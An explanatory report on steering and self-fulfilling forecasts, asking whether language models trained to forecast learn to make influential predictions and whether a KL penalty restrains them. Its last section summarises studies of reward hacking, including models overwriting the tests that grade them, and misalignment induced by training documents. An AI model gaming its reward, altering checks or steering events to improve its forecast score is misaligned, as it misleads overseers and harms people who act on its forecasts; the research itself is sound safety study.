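# Do pretrained language models start out inclined to make persuasive and self-fulfilling forecasts, and does a KL penalty restrain them?

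## What is a steering forecast, and how are language models trained to forecast?

A performative forecast is a forecast that affects the event it describes. A newspaper that predicts a run on a bank can start one, and a warning about an epidemic can prompt the measures that stop it. The term comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is a performative utterance because it makes a promise instead of describing one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in machine learning to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues about predictive models that change their own data once deployed. The effect can make a prediction more or less accurate, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient because a model gives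 that patient a high chance of dying, and the patient then dies as predicted. The prediction instead turns out wrong when a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted and staff arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

Developers now train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to assign probabilities to world events, and reward them for accuracy once the outcomes are known. If people act on those probabilities, the training could end up rewarding forecasts for their influence. The models may also produce influential forecasts before any reward favours them, because they were first trained on human writing that includes such forecasts and accounts of their effects.

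### Steering, self-fulfilling and persuasive forecasts

A steering forecast is one whose publication changes the event's probability in a way that improves the forecast's score. The definition does not require intent, so the forecast could come from a deliberate manipulator, a careless columnist or a text generator with no aims.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if it equals the event's probability once the forecast is public. Mathematicians would call such a forecast a fixed point. In ordinary speech, "self-fulfilling" implies that the forecast caused its own success, but the technical term also covers forecasts that don't affect the event. For example, an accurate forecast of a 30% chance of rain is a fixed point because publishing it doesn't change the chance of rain.

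A persuasive forecast is one whose wording or reasoning changes what readers believe or do. Persuasion is a common route to steering, but neither implies the other. An essay predicting the date of an eclipse may convince every reader without affecting the eclipse. A persuasive warning that a bank will fail may lead a regulator to rescue it, which worsens the forecast's score. A bare "0.9" probability that the bank will fail, with no argument attached, can steer if enough depositors trust its source.

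Suppose a bank would fail with probability 0.3 if nobody published a forecast. A published forecast of 0.3 leaves depositors calm, and the probability stays at 0.3. A published forecast of 0.9 frightens them into withdrawing their money, and the probability rises to 0.9. Each forecast matches the probability that results from publishing it, so both are fixed points.

The Brier score is the usual way to grade such forecasts, and a lower score is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

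| Published forecast | Loss if the bank fails | Loss if it survives | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 (30% of the time) | 0.09 (70%) | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 (90% of the time) | 0.81 (10%) | 0.09 |

Training that uses the negative of the Brier score as its reward therefore gives the forecast of 0.9 an average of 0.12 more reward. That difference is the reward gap, and it comes entirely from the depositors' reaction. If they had ignored the forecast of 0.9, the bank would still have failed with probability 0.3, and the expected loss would have been 0.57. So 0.9 is a steering forecast, and 0.3 is the ordinary forecast for the same question.

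### Why an honest scoring rule can reward steering

This looks odd at first, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The guarantee has a condition, which is that the forecast cannot influence the event. Some algebra shows what happens without it. If the forecast is p and the event's true probability is q, then

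expected Brier loss = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures inaccuracy. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and ranges from 0 when q is 0 or 1 to 0.25 when q is one half. If q is fixed, a forecaster can only reduce the first term, so their best strategy is to forecast honestly. When q responds to p, they can also reduce the second term by making the event more predictable. In the bank example, both forecasts have zero inaccuracy, so the gap of 0.12 comes entirely from the second term.

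In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) work this out for proper scoring rules in general. They consider an expert who knows how each possible forecast would change the event's probability and picks the forecast with the highest expected score. For any strictly proper rule (one whose expected score only honest reporting maximises when forecasts don't affect the outcome), the expected score of an accurate forecast is a convex, or upward-curving, function of the forecast. So on a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or lowest one available. Under the Brier score, it is the one further from one half.

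In their bank-run example, a forecast of p makes the probability of a run p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which gives fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09 (this report's calculation), so the middle one is much the worst. The expert can do better than all three by forecasting a run with certainty. A forecast of 1 makes the true probability about 0.946 and has an expected loss of only 0.054. This forecast is slightly too high, but its loss is lower because it makes the outcome more certain than it is at any of the fixed points.

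This is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how smoothly the world responds to forecasts, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly drawn response functions. On average, the optimal forecast differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of five numbers. A steering forecast therefore need not be accurate. Checking a model's calibration is also not enough to show whether its forecasts steer, since the bank forecast of 0.9 would pass.

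Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown for yes-or-no questions that strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and he constructed a class of alternative rules that removes this incentive within his model. Both papers describe which forecasts score best, but whether a training process finds those forecasts depends on how it assigns credit. Oesterheld and colleagues also analyse procedures that adjust the forecast to match the event's probability while holding that probability fixed, let the world respond, and repeat. Under suitable conditions these procedures settle on a fixed point, but which one depends on incidental details such as the starting forecast, because no step rewards a forecast for changing the event's probability.

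Reinforcement learning from real outcomes can give that credit, but only if readers saw the forecast before the event resolved. A forecast on a historical question can't change the outcome, so the reward gap is zero.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Sometimes a forecast affects the outcome in such a way that no forecast can be correct. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified Covid example. If the published probability of many infections exceeds one half, policy makers impose social distancing, which keeps infections low. Otherwise they do nothing, and many people are infected. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1.

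Oesterheld and colleagues note that a fixed point always exists when the event's probability responds continuously to the forecast. That guarantee doesn't apply to the Covid example, because the policy switches on abruptly at one half. The Brier score is still best at a forecast of exactly one half, where the loss is 0.25, distancing stays off and the outbreak is certain. A forecast just above one half prevents the outbreak and has almost the same loss, so the score gives a forecaster little reason to prefer one outcome over the other.

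As a remedy, Boeken and colleagues propose conditional forecasts, such as many infections if there is no distancing and few if there is. Both statements are true whichever policy follows, because the forecast affects infections only through the policy, which each statement takes as given. However, they also prove that ordinary proper scoring rules do not in general elicit correct conditional forecasts when the forecast can influence which condition occurs.

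### From web text to a trained forecaster

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large amount of text. The resulting base model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt. Sampling draws one continuation at random according to those probabilities, so an output with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once in a thousand draws.

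A base model continues text, so it may not stop after answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had later training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. The first step in this later training is supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on selected examples of prompts with good responses. Fine-tuning can make a type of output more or less common, so the probability of a steering forecast may change between the base model and the start of reinforcement learning. Here, "pretrained prior" covers the probabilities at both points, before any reward has changed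 them.

Reinforcement learning then replaces imitation with scoring. The model, now called the policy, produces outputs that are scored, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. For forecasting, the prompt is a question about a future event, and the output is usually some reasoning that ends in a probability. The forecast is scored against what happened, as in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). *FutureWorld* (2026), a live training environment for forecasting agents, uses the same reward as the bank example, the negative squared difference between the model's probability and the outcome. An output without a valid probability gets −1, the worst possible reward.

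*FutureWorld* applies that reward through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the common form of group-relative training. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. It then raises the probability of outputs that score above the average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Using the group's average saves compute because the training doesn't need a second network to estimate how much reward a question normally yields.

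A group of eight forecasts for the bank might contain seven at 0.3 and one at 0.9. If each has its own readers and its own outcome, as in a simulation, the expected reward is −0.21 for each forecast of 0.3 and −0.09 for the forecast of 0.9, and the average is −0.195. The forecast of 0.9 is 0.105 above the average, and the others are 0.015 below it. (A single real bank would have only one outcome, shared by all eight forecasts, and the comparison would then depend on which forecast people had read.) Individual rewards are far noisier than these expected values. After a forecast of 0.9, the bank still survives one time in ten, and the reward is then −0.81.

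In outcome-scored training with GRPO, every token of an output receives the same credit, as Lambert explains. An alarming paragraph that precedes a successful "0.9" therefore becomes more likely along with the number, whether or not the paragraph contributed to the success. Standard GRPO also divides each output's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, finds that this division can distort the probability a model learns to report. A model could thus learn to exaggerate for reasons unrelated to influence.

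### The KL penalty

Rewards are imperfect, and a policy that pursues one without restraint can drift into strange outputs that happen to score well. The standard precaution is to make the policy pay for moving away from a frozen earlier version of itself, the reference policy. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The first term, the expected reward, is the average score of the policy's own samples, and it pushes the policy toward outputs that score well. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. Each output sampled from the policy contributes the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, and the divergence is the average of these contributions, measured in nats. An output that has become ten times as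 probable as it was under the reference policy contributes about 2.3 nats each time it is sampled, and one whose probability has not changed contributes zero.

Beta is the amount of reward subtracted per nat. If beta is 0.1, the penalty for that tenfold increase is 0.23 per sample, nearly twice the reward gap in the bank example. If beta is 0.01, the penalty is 0.023, much smaller than the gap. A larger beta keeps the policy nearer its starting point, but how near also depends on the size of the reward gap.

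According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, the reference policy is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which is a source of fluency and reasonable responses. Lambert adds that it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. In both cases, the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, not the quality of outputs, so keeping a habit that the reference policy already has incurs no penalty.

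Developers use the penalty partly to prevent reward hacking, which is earning reward in a way the designers did not want. Steering forecasts are a less clear case of reward hacking because the reward in the bank example contains no bug, and the forecast of 0.9 does have the better Brier score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent model-training projects that left the penalty out, so we can't assume that a given model was trained with it.

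Whether a trained forecaster ends up steering therefore depends on two quantities, which require different evidence. The first is the starting probability of steering forecasts, which depends on the pretraining text and the effects of fine-tuning. The second is the factor by which training multiplies that probability, which depends on the reward gap, how often sampling produces a steering forecast, and beta, the weight of the KL penalty. A small starting probability may still grow large if the penalty is weak, while a strong penalty does little to reduce steering forecasts that were already common.

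## What does written text say about forecasts that move markets, panics and opinion?

Pretraining text helps determine how likely a model is to make steering forecasts at the start. This text includes accounts of forecasts that changed events, mainly in histories, economics papers and journalism. It also includes forecasts meant to change events, and ordinary forecasts, such as weather reports, that don't affect what they predict. A model can learn something different from each kind.

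Accounts of influential forecasts describe how the forecast affected events. The best known is in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), the sociology essay that coined the phrase. In 1932, depositors at a sound bank hear a rumour that it is insolvent and queue to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals make it insolvent. To predict the next words of such a passage well, a model has to learn that rumours of a bank's failure lead to withdrawals that cause it to fail.

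Forecasts written to change events seldom explain how they are meant to do so. A central bank announces where it expects interest rates to go, partly so that firms and households will plan around the announcement. A short seller, who profits if a share price falls, publishes a report predicting that it will. A campaign circulates a polling memo to persuade donors that its candidate can still win, and an alarmed post online tells readers that petrol will run out by Friday. A model can learn mostly a style from these texts, with a confident number, a deadline and a reason to act now. It could reproduce that style without representing the effect on readers.

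Ordinary forecasts are statistically linked to the outcomes later reported in the news. If reports of bank failures often follow predictions of them, next-word training will pick up the pattern whether the forecaster caused the failure or merely saw it coming. Some forecasters also control the outcome, as a central bank does when it forecasts its own interest rate.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a review of the evidence, Biggs (2011) distinguishes self-fulfilling prophecies from foresight by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. This everyday sense of "self-fulfilling" is narrower than the fixed point in the previous section. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the causation for ordinary foresight. Merton had described the same mistake as a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the course of events as proof of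 having been right. So a forecast that steered events will often enter the written record as a good forecast, with no sign of its influence.

### Panics

Biggs reviews statistical studies of American banks before federal deposit insurance and finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks like the fictional one in Merton's parable. Runs did force sound banks to suspend withdrawals. In the panic of 1893, the banks that suspended and later reopened had looked no different beforehand from those that escaped trouble. But the banks that failed in the 1930s, including in the Chicago panic of 1932 where Merton's story is set, were already weaker than the survivors. Solvent banks kept the confidence of large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances.

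Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a forecast. Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, ran 18 sessions of a bank-run game, each with ten people and 50 paid rounds. In every round, each player had one unit of money in the bank and chose whether to withdraw it or wait. Waiting paid more if enough others waited, and could pay nothing if too many withdrew. Before each choice, everyone saw the same forecast of high or low withdrawals. The forecasts were random, and players were told so in the instructions.

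The effect depended on how unsure players were about what the others would do. When waiting paid better as long as more than two of the ten players waited, almost nobody withdrew, with an average of 0.26 withdrawals after a high forecast and 0.21 after a low one. When waiting paid better only if all ten waited, most players withdrew whatever the forecast, averaging 8.78 and 8.09 withdrawals. In the middle condition, where waiting paid better only if more than seven waited, a high forecast raised withdrawals by about five players out of ten. Four of the six groups in that condition followed the forecasts to the end. The other two followed them at first and then withdrew in nearly every round. The journal version, *Strategic uncertainty and the power of extrinsic signals* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2019), also reports strong responses in only one of the three conditions.

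The players had some reason to take a random forecast seriously, because the experimenters had fixed the withdrawals in six practice rounds so that every forecast came true. People might take a forecaster with a good record seriously for a similar reason.

Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, recruited 1,246 people for the same game and put most of them in groups of 78 to 90. They counted a group as following the forecasts if at least 80% of its members did so over the last ten rounds. None of the 12 large groups met that standard, and only two of the 18 groups of ten did. Six of the groups of ten had the same payoffs, and equally persistent forecasts, as the responsive groups of 2014, but none of those six met the standard. The earlier result therefore looks fragile even in groups of the original size.

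Eight of the large groups had the riskier payoffs, and all eight ended up withdrawing regardless of the forecast. Once they had settled into this pattern, every forecast of heavy withdrawals came true, but none influenced the outcome. Someone who read only about those rounds would wrongly credit the forecaster with either foresight or influence.

Stories about real panics usually lack a comparison of this kind. In June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning whether IndyMac, an American bank, was viable. Arifovic and Jiang note that the letter was blamed for the panic among depositors. Nobody can check whether they would have panicked without it.

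### Markets

Biggs treats Charles Ponzi's scheme of 1920 as a natural experiment, because only the investors' belief could produce the promised return. Ponzi promised investors in Boston a return of 50% in 45 days, supposedly from trading postal coupons between countries, but he never attempted the trade. By January, his agent had persuaded 17 people to invest an average of 100 dollars each. The sums invested then quadrupled every month, and about 20,000 people invested in July. New deposits paid the earlier investors what Ponzi had predicted, and those investors recruited their friends. The prediction kept coming true until the deposits stopped, and then it failed for everyone still holding a certificate. Unlike an outside forecaster, Ponzi also made the payments himself.

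A laboratory market comes closer to pure forecasting. Arifovic and Jiang describe a 2005 experiment by Duffy and Fisher in which trade could settle at either of two prices, and a public forecast of the price level was enough to coordinate traders on one of them. That market had only five buyers and five sellers, so the doubts about group size apply here too. Field evidence covers far more people but is harder to interpret. Arifovic and Jiang also cite a study which found that, between January 2009 and October 2011, borrowing costs for Greece, Ireland and Portugal were higher relative to Germany's when politicians used more negative words. Bad news could explain some of this link, because politicians also speak more gloomily when the news is bad.

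Trading on a forecast can also undermine it. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, argues that trading on a profitable pattern moves prices in a way that uses the pattern up. Suppose a trusted analyst predicts that a share priced at 100 will reach 110 in a month, and readers immediately buy, pushing the price to 108. If it then reaches 110, the price forecast was right, but someone who bought at 108 gains less than 2% instead of 10%. Publishing the forecast moved the price towards the prediction and removed most of the predicted profit. The essay is conceptual and offers no new estimates of how quickly this happens. It allows that a pattern can survive if it is too small or too expensive to trade.

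Whether such a forecast counts as a success can depend on when it is scored. For example, a famous investor might warn that private equity funds, which buy companies not traded on a stock exchange, will do badly. Money then leaves the funds and their value falls, as predicted. With less to spend, the managers buy only the most promising companies, and returns later rise. The warning that looked self-fulfilling after one year now looks mistaken after five.

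### Opinion

A false report that something is popular can help make it popular. Biggs describes an online experiment by Salganik and Watts in which visitors could listen to and download songs by real bands and see how often others had downloaded each one. Partway through, the experimenters reversed the ranking, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. Downloads shifted sharply toward the songs with inflated counts, although the very best songs gradually rose again in the ranking.

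Those counts were false reports about the present, whereas experiments on teachers used predictions. Researchers picked pupils at random and told the teacher that these pupils had especially high potential. Biggs reports that in the most favourable conditions, with the prediction made at the start of the school year, the chosen pupils later scored 0.32 standard deviations above the others on IQ tests. About 63% of them beat the median of the control group, where 50% would mean no effect. However, teachers' own expectations mostly match pupils' earlier results, so false expectations that could fulfil themselves seem to be uncommon outside experiments.

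For political opinion, the fullest account of the mechanism is Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, a paper from the research department of a private firm. It concerns prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and where the public reads the price as a probability. The proposed loop has four steps:

1. The market publishes a signal that an outcome has become more or less likely.
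2. Audiences take the signal as evidence of informed consensus.
3. They change what they do. Donors move money, journalists reframe their stories and campaigns revise their plans.
4. Those changes alter the conditions that produce the outcome.

The second step depends on the price being public. Many donors may privately doubt a candidate but not act, because none of them knows whether the others share the doubt. When the price is public, each donor knows that the others have seen it too. Nechepurenko expects donors, party leaders and the media to respond much more than voters, for whom the existing evidence is mixed.

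The main political example is President Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 election. Before his debate with Donald Trump on 27 June, prices on the prediction market Polymarket implied about a 19% chance that Biden would withdraw. That rose to 33% during the debate and roughly 50% the next day, and he withdrew on 21 July. But donors and party leaders had also watched the debate, and they had polls, internal party data and each other's reactions to guide them. Nechepurenko calls this the counterfactual problem and accepts that how much the market itself contributed remains an open question. Measuring its contribution would take an event that moved the price without changing anything else about the candidate's prospects, or a statistical model that could separate the market's effect from other influences.

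Nechepurenko says the strongest evidence comes from finance, but that evidence has the same gap. After a high inflation figure in April 2024, the market-implied chance of an interest-rate cut in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. Traders and firms adjusted to the new probability, which supports the third step. The fourth step would require that this probability also influenced the Federal Reserve, but Nechepurenko says only that such shifts did not determine its policy.

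The paper also proposes an index to predict when a price move will influence people. It multiplies measures of how long the move lasts, how one-sided the trading is and how widely it is spread among traders. After the debate, Trump's price on Polymarket rose by 11 cents on the dollar but was only 2 cents up four hours later, and the move scores about 0.15. After the attempt to assassinate him in July, an 11-cent rise lasted, and that move scores about 0.68. Nechepurenko had no figures for how concentrated the trading was and assumed a moderate level. The scores have not been checked against what donors or journalists did afterwards.

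A confident political forecast may also defeat itself, if the favourite's supporters relax and opponents turn out. Betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of the 2016 Brexit referendum. Later that year, major forecasts gave Hillary Clinton an 84–90% chance in mid-October, and one bookmaker reportedly paid out early on her victory. Remain and Clinton both lost. Nechepurenko presents these cases as suggestive only, which seems right, since even with perfect calibration, outcomes given a 75% chance fail to happen one time in four.

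### Why the record probably overstates influence

A successful warning can make its author look foolish, which is sometimes called the prophet's paradox. In the Bible, Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants repent, and the city survives. A teacher who tells a pupil that she will fail may frighten her into studying, and her pass then makes the teacher seem a poor judge. People trust the forecaster less because the warning worked, and the forecaster may hold back the next one. Politicians face a similar problem with precautions, because money spent on preventing a disaster looks wasted when the disaster doesn't happen. A conditional forecast ("you will fail unless you study") avoids the problem, much as in the previous section's Covid example.

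A self-fulfilling forecast brings its author no such embarrassment and makes a better story than a forecast that changed nothing, so writers probably retell self-fulfilling forecasts more often. Merton gave what he called the "suicidal prophecy" a single footnote. Biggs left it out for lack of space and notes that it has attracted little attention. By contrast, Brandmayr (2022), in *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, ranks Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy among the most successful theories in sociology.

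Writers' preference for good stories could greatly distort the record. As an invented example, suppose that 10 forecasts in 1,000 bring about the events they predict, and that writers later discuss half of those but only 1% of the rest. They would then discuss 5 self-fulfilling forecasts and about 10 others, so about a third of the forecasts discussed would be self-fulfilling, compared with 1% of all forecasts made. A model that learned only from these retellings would greatly overestimate how often forecasts bring about what they predict.

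Two things work against this. Pretraining text also contains forecasts as first published, including many weather reports, match previews and company outlooks that nobody retold. And when people mistook influence for foresight, they described a steering forecast as an ordinary one, so the text hides its influence rather than exaggerating it. No published count of these kinds of text in a pretraining corpus has turned up, so their shares are unknown. Whether training on them makes a model more likely to write steering forecasts is a separate question.

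### Telling a model about market feedback

Park (2026), in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, tested whether prompting models with an explanation of feedback changes how well they forecast a market. The explanation came from the investor George Soros, whose theory of reflexivity holds that prices alter the business conditions they are supposed to reflect. A rising share price, for example, makes it easier for a company to raise money, which improves its finances and seems to justify the price.

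GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro forecast the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, month by month through the dot-com bubble (1996–2001) and the global financial crisis (2004–2009), 72 months each. For every month, a model was given the previous 36 or 60 months of data and predicted the stage of the cycle and the direction and size of the next move. All three had trained on text written after both episodes, so Park removed the dates and rescaled the prices to stop the models from recalling the outcomes.

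Prompt A contained prices and a description of seven stages of boom and bust. Each later prompt added to the one before, with B adding company earnings, C adding Soros's theory, and D adding an explanation of how the theory applies at each stage. The table shows the share of months, across both episodes, in which the model predicted the right direction.

| Model and months of data | A: prices | B: + earnings | C: + theory | D: + theory by stage |
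|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 60 | 52.8% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5, 36 | 54.9% | 54.2% | 53.5% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 | 56.2% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 | 56.2% | 56.2% | 54.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 60 | 54.9% | 57.6% | 56.9% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 36 | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 56.9% |

With 60 months of data, GPT-5 improved as Park added the theory. With 36 months it got worse, and Park attributes this to the theory making it predict falls too early. Gemini gained a little in both settings and Claude showed no consistent benefit. Park also calculated the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, for a trader who followed each set of forecasts. For GPT-5 with 60 months of data, the ratio rose from 0.13 under prompt A to 0.44 under prompt D, compared with 0.35 for holding the index throughout. Results were generally better for the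 financial crisis, when falling prices damaged the banks directly, than for the dot-com bubble, when shares stayed expensive for years before they fell.

The numbers are too small to be confident that the differences between models are "not noise", as Park says. GPT-5's largest gain is nine more correct months out of 144, or about six percentage points, and chance alone would typically move a score based on 144 guesses by about four. The comparison is also weaker than the labels suggest, because the description of stages in prompt A already mentions a "self-reinforcing loop", so the models always had some account of feedback when forecasting.

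The experiment tested whether the models could use a theory about how other people's beliefs move a market. The models could not influence the prices themselves, because the prices were decades old. Park leaves testing a prompt that presents the forecaster as a participant in the market it is forecasting to future work.

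## Does learning about steering forecasts make a model likely to write them?

The argument that learning about steering forecasts makes a model likely to write them has four steps. Pretraining text describes forecasts that changed events and includes forecasts meant to do so. The model learns from this text what such forecasts do and how people write them. A forecasting question then leads the model to draw on what it learned, and sampling eventually produces a steering forecast. The text certainly exists, but each of the later steps can fail. For example, a model can learn that rumours cause bank runs without becoming any more likely to start a rumour.

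How often a model writes steering forecasts depends a lot on the kind of writing the prompt evokes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt leads a model to write like a campaigner in 2% of samples and like a careful analyst in the rest. If half of the campaigner's forecasts would steer, and one in a thousand of the analyst's would do so by accident, then about 1.1% of samples steer, and about 90% of those are in the campaigner's style. In this example, the model imitates people who chose forecasts for their effect, but doesn't itself choose forecasts that way.

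### Would a predictor choose its outputs for their effects?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a stronger claim in 2019, that a model trained only to predict might pick outputs because of what they cause. He imagined asking an advanced text predictor to name a promising material for solar cells, then training it further on journal articles about whatever it named. Suppose the articles about pyrite are confusing and those about hematite are clear. To predict the next word well, a model often has to guess what comes much later, so the predictor may score each answer by how plausible the whole continuation looks. It could then favour hematite because the articles that follow are easier to predict.

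A commenter replied that a consistent set of probabilities has no such bias. Suppose a model assigns 60% to pyrite, followed by one of 1,000 equally likely articles, and 40% to hematite, followed by one of only ten. Each hematite article then has a probability of 4%, and each pyrite article 0.06%. A search for the most probable complete text would return hematite, but ordinary sampling would still produce pyrite 60% of the time, because the small probabilities add up. Byrnes accepted the logic but doubted that the rules of thumb inside a real system would always follow it.

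The commenter also argued that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, doesn't push a predictor towards manipulation. If the model predicts that the EU will pass a law about potatoes and the training text has "corn" instead, the update makes "corn" more likely. The update doesn't depend on anything that predicting "potatoes" might have caused.

Byrnes had come to expect by 2021, when he wrote *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, that the behavior he originally worried about would be a reasoning error that a capable model would gradually learn to correct. He also explained that ordinary pretraining gives a model no incentive to manipulate, because the text it predicts is already written and no guess can change it.

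That protection disappears if people act on a model's predictions and the results enter its training data. Byrnes gives the example of investors who secretly watch a model's predictions of share prices. If the model keeps predicting a rise that hasn't come, they buy, which pushes the price up, but they ignore predicted falls because they don't like betting against shares. Predicted rises therefore come true more often than predicted falls, and the model gradually stops predicting falls. Ordinary error correction has then made its forecasts more self-fulfilling. As a remedy, Byrnes proposes giving the model data on what the investors did, so that it can learn that their buying raised the price.

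Rewarding sampled outputs removes the protection more directly. Supervised prediction makes the document's words more probable, whereas reinforcement learning makes the model's own words more probable when they score well. The score comes after readers have reacted, so in the bank example the forecast of 0.9 scores better because of the run it causes. Training can reinforce the forecast from that score alone, without representing the depositors or how the forecast frightened them. Byrnes draws the same contrast, noting that trial and error would keep and improve any trick that happened to work.

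The commenter's reply therefore covers pretraining and fine-tuning on fixed examples, but not reinforcement learning on published forecasts. It also fails if developers publish a model's forecasts and then fine-tune the model on the ones that scored best. Every update imitates fixed text, as in supervised learning, but the selection has already favoured forecasts that changed events. Even training on history alone doesn't settle what a model will do once it can tell that its forecasts have readers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this awareness as one of several routes to steering.

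### Can text about a behaviour change behaviour?

A model can imitate behaviour it has read about without such an incentive. The best evidence that reading about a behaviour can change what a model does comes from research on misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers or users don't want, such as deceiving them.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They used other language models to generate millions of stories, news reports and papers in which an AI faces a tempting choice. The AI behaves well in one version and badly in the other. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two options, one of them misaligned. The synthetic documents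 covered the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

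Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on scenarios they didn't cover, while documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect, and only on the scenarios they covered. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the figures of 45% and 51% may partly reflect models with no firm tendency either way.

Further training reduced the benefit but didn't eliminate it. After identical fine-tuning for chat, and with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. That gap of 25 points was down from 36 before fine-tuning. The model trained on text about misaligned AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to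 target. They didn't test reinforcement learning.

The result looks weaker in a larger model. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a model about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents after pretraining, then applied supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On the two-option questions, the models still differed in the expected order, but by less. On more realistic chat tests, the model trained on documents about good AI and the one trained on documents about bad AI mostly scored about the same, and both matched or beat a model trained on neither. On tests where the model acts as an agent, including coding problems that can only be passed by cheating, the three were indistinguishable on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent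 topic, however the AI in them behaved.

Reward hacking resembles steering more closely. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary report from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers trained models on one of two sets of documents that discussed reward hacking without giving examples of it. The first set described a Claude that often hacks its reward, and the second described a Claude that never does. In the largest model of one series, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. In a separate Haiku model, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. One model in the series showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why.

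The Haiku model rarely attempted a more blatant cheat, overwriting the test that graded it. When a coding task showed it how, it tried in 0.09% of cases after training on documents about a Claude that hacks, compared with 0.02% without those documents. More realistic training afterwards reduced this behaviour to about zero and greatly weakened the other effects. The effects that remained tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, while supervised fine-tuning replaces them with outside examples.

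They also ran a small experiment on whether fine-tuning reliably removes a habit. Some models were trained on the documents and then given supervised fine-tuning, after which their reasoning showed very little reward-seeking. The researchers then put these models in a toy environment that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, but those trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude showed much more reward-seeking reasoning than the rest. A low rate of such reasoning after fine-tuning may therefore hide a difference between models that can reappear when hacking is rewarded.

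The documents a model was trained on earlier can also change what it learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification, a written account of how a model should behave. Models trained on documents about different specifications could then adopt different values from identical fine-tuning. By analogy, though nobody has tested this, fine-tuning on the same calibrated forecasts might teach one model to report what it believes and another to get the best score by any means.

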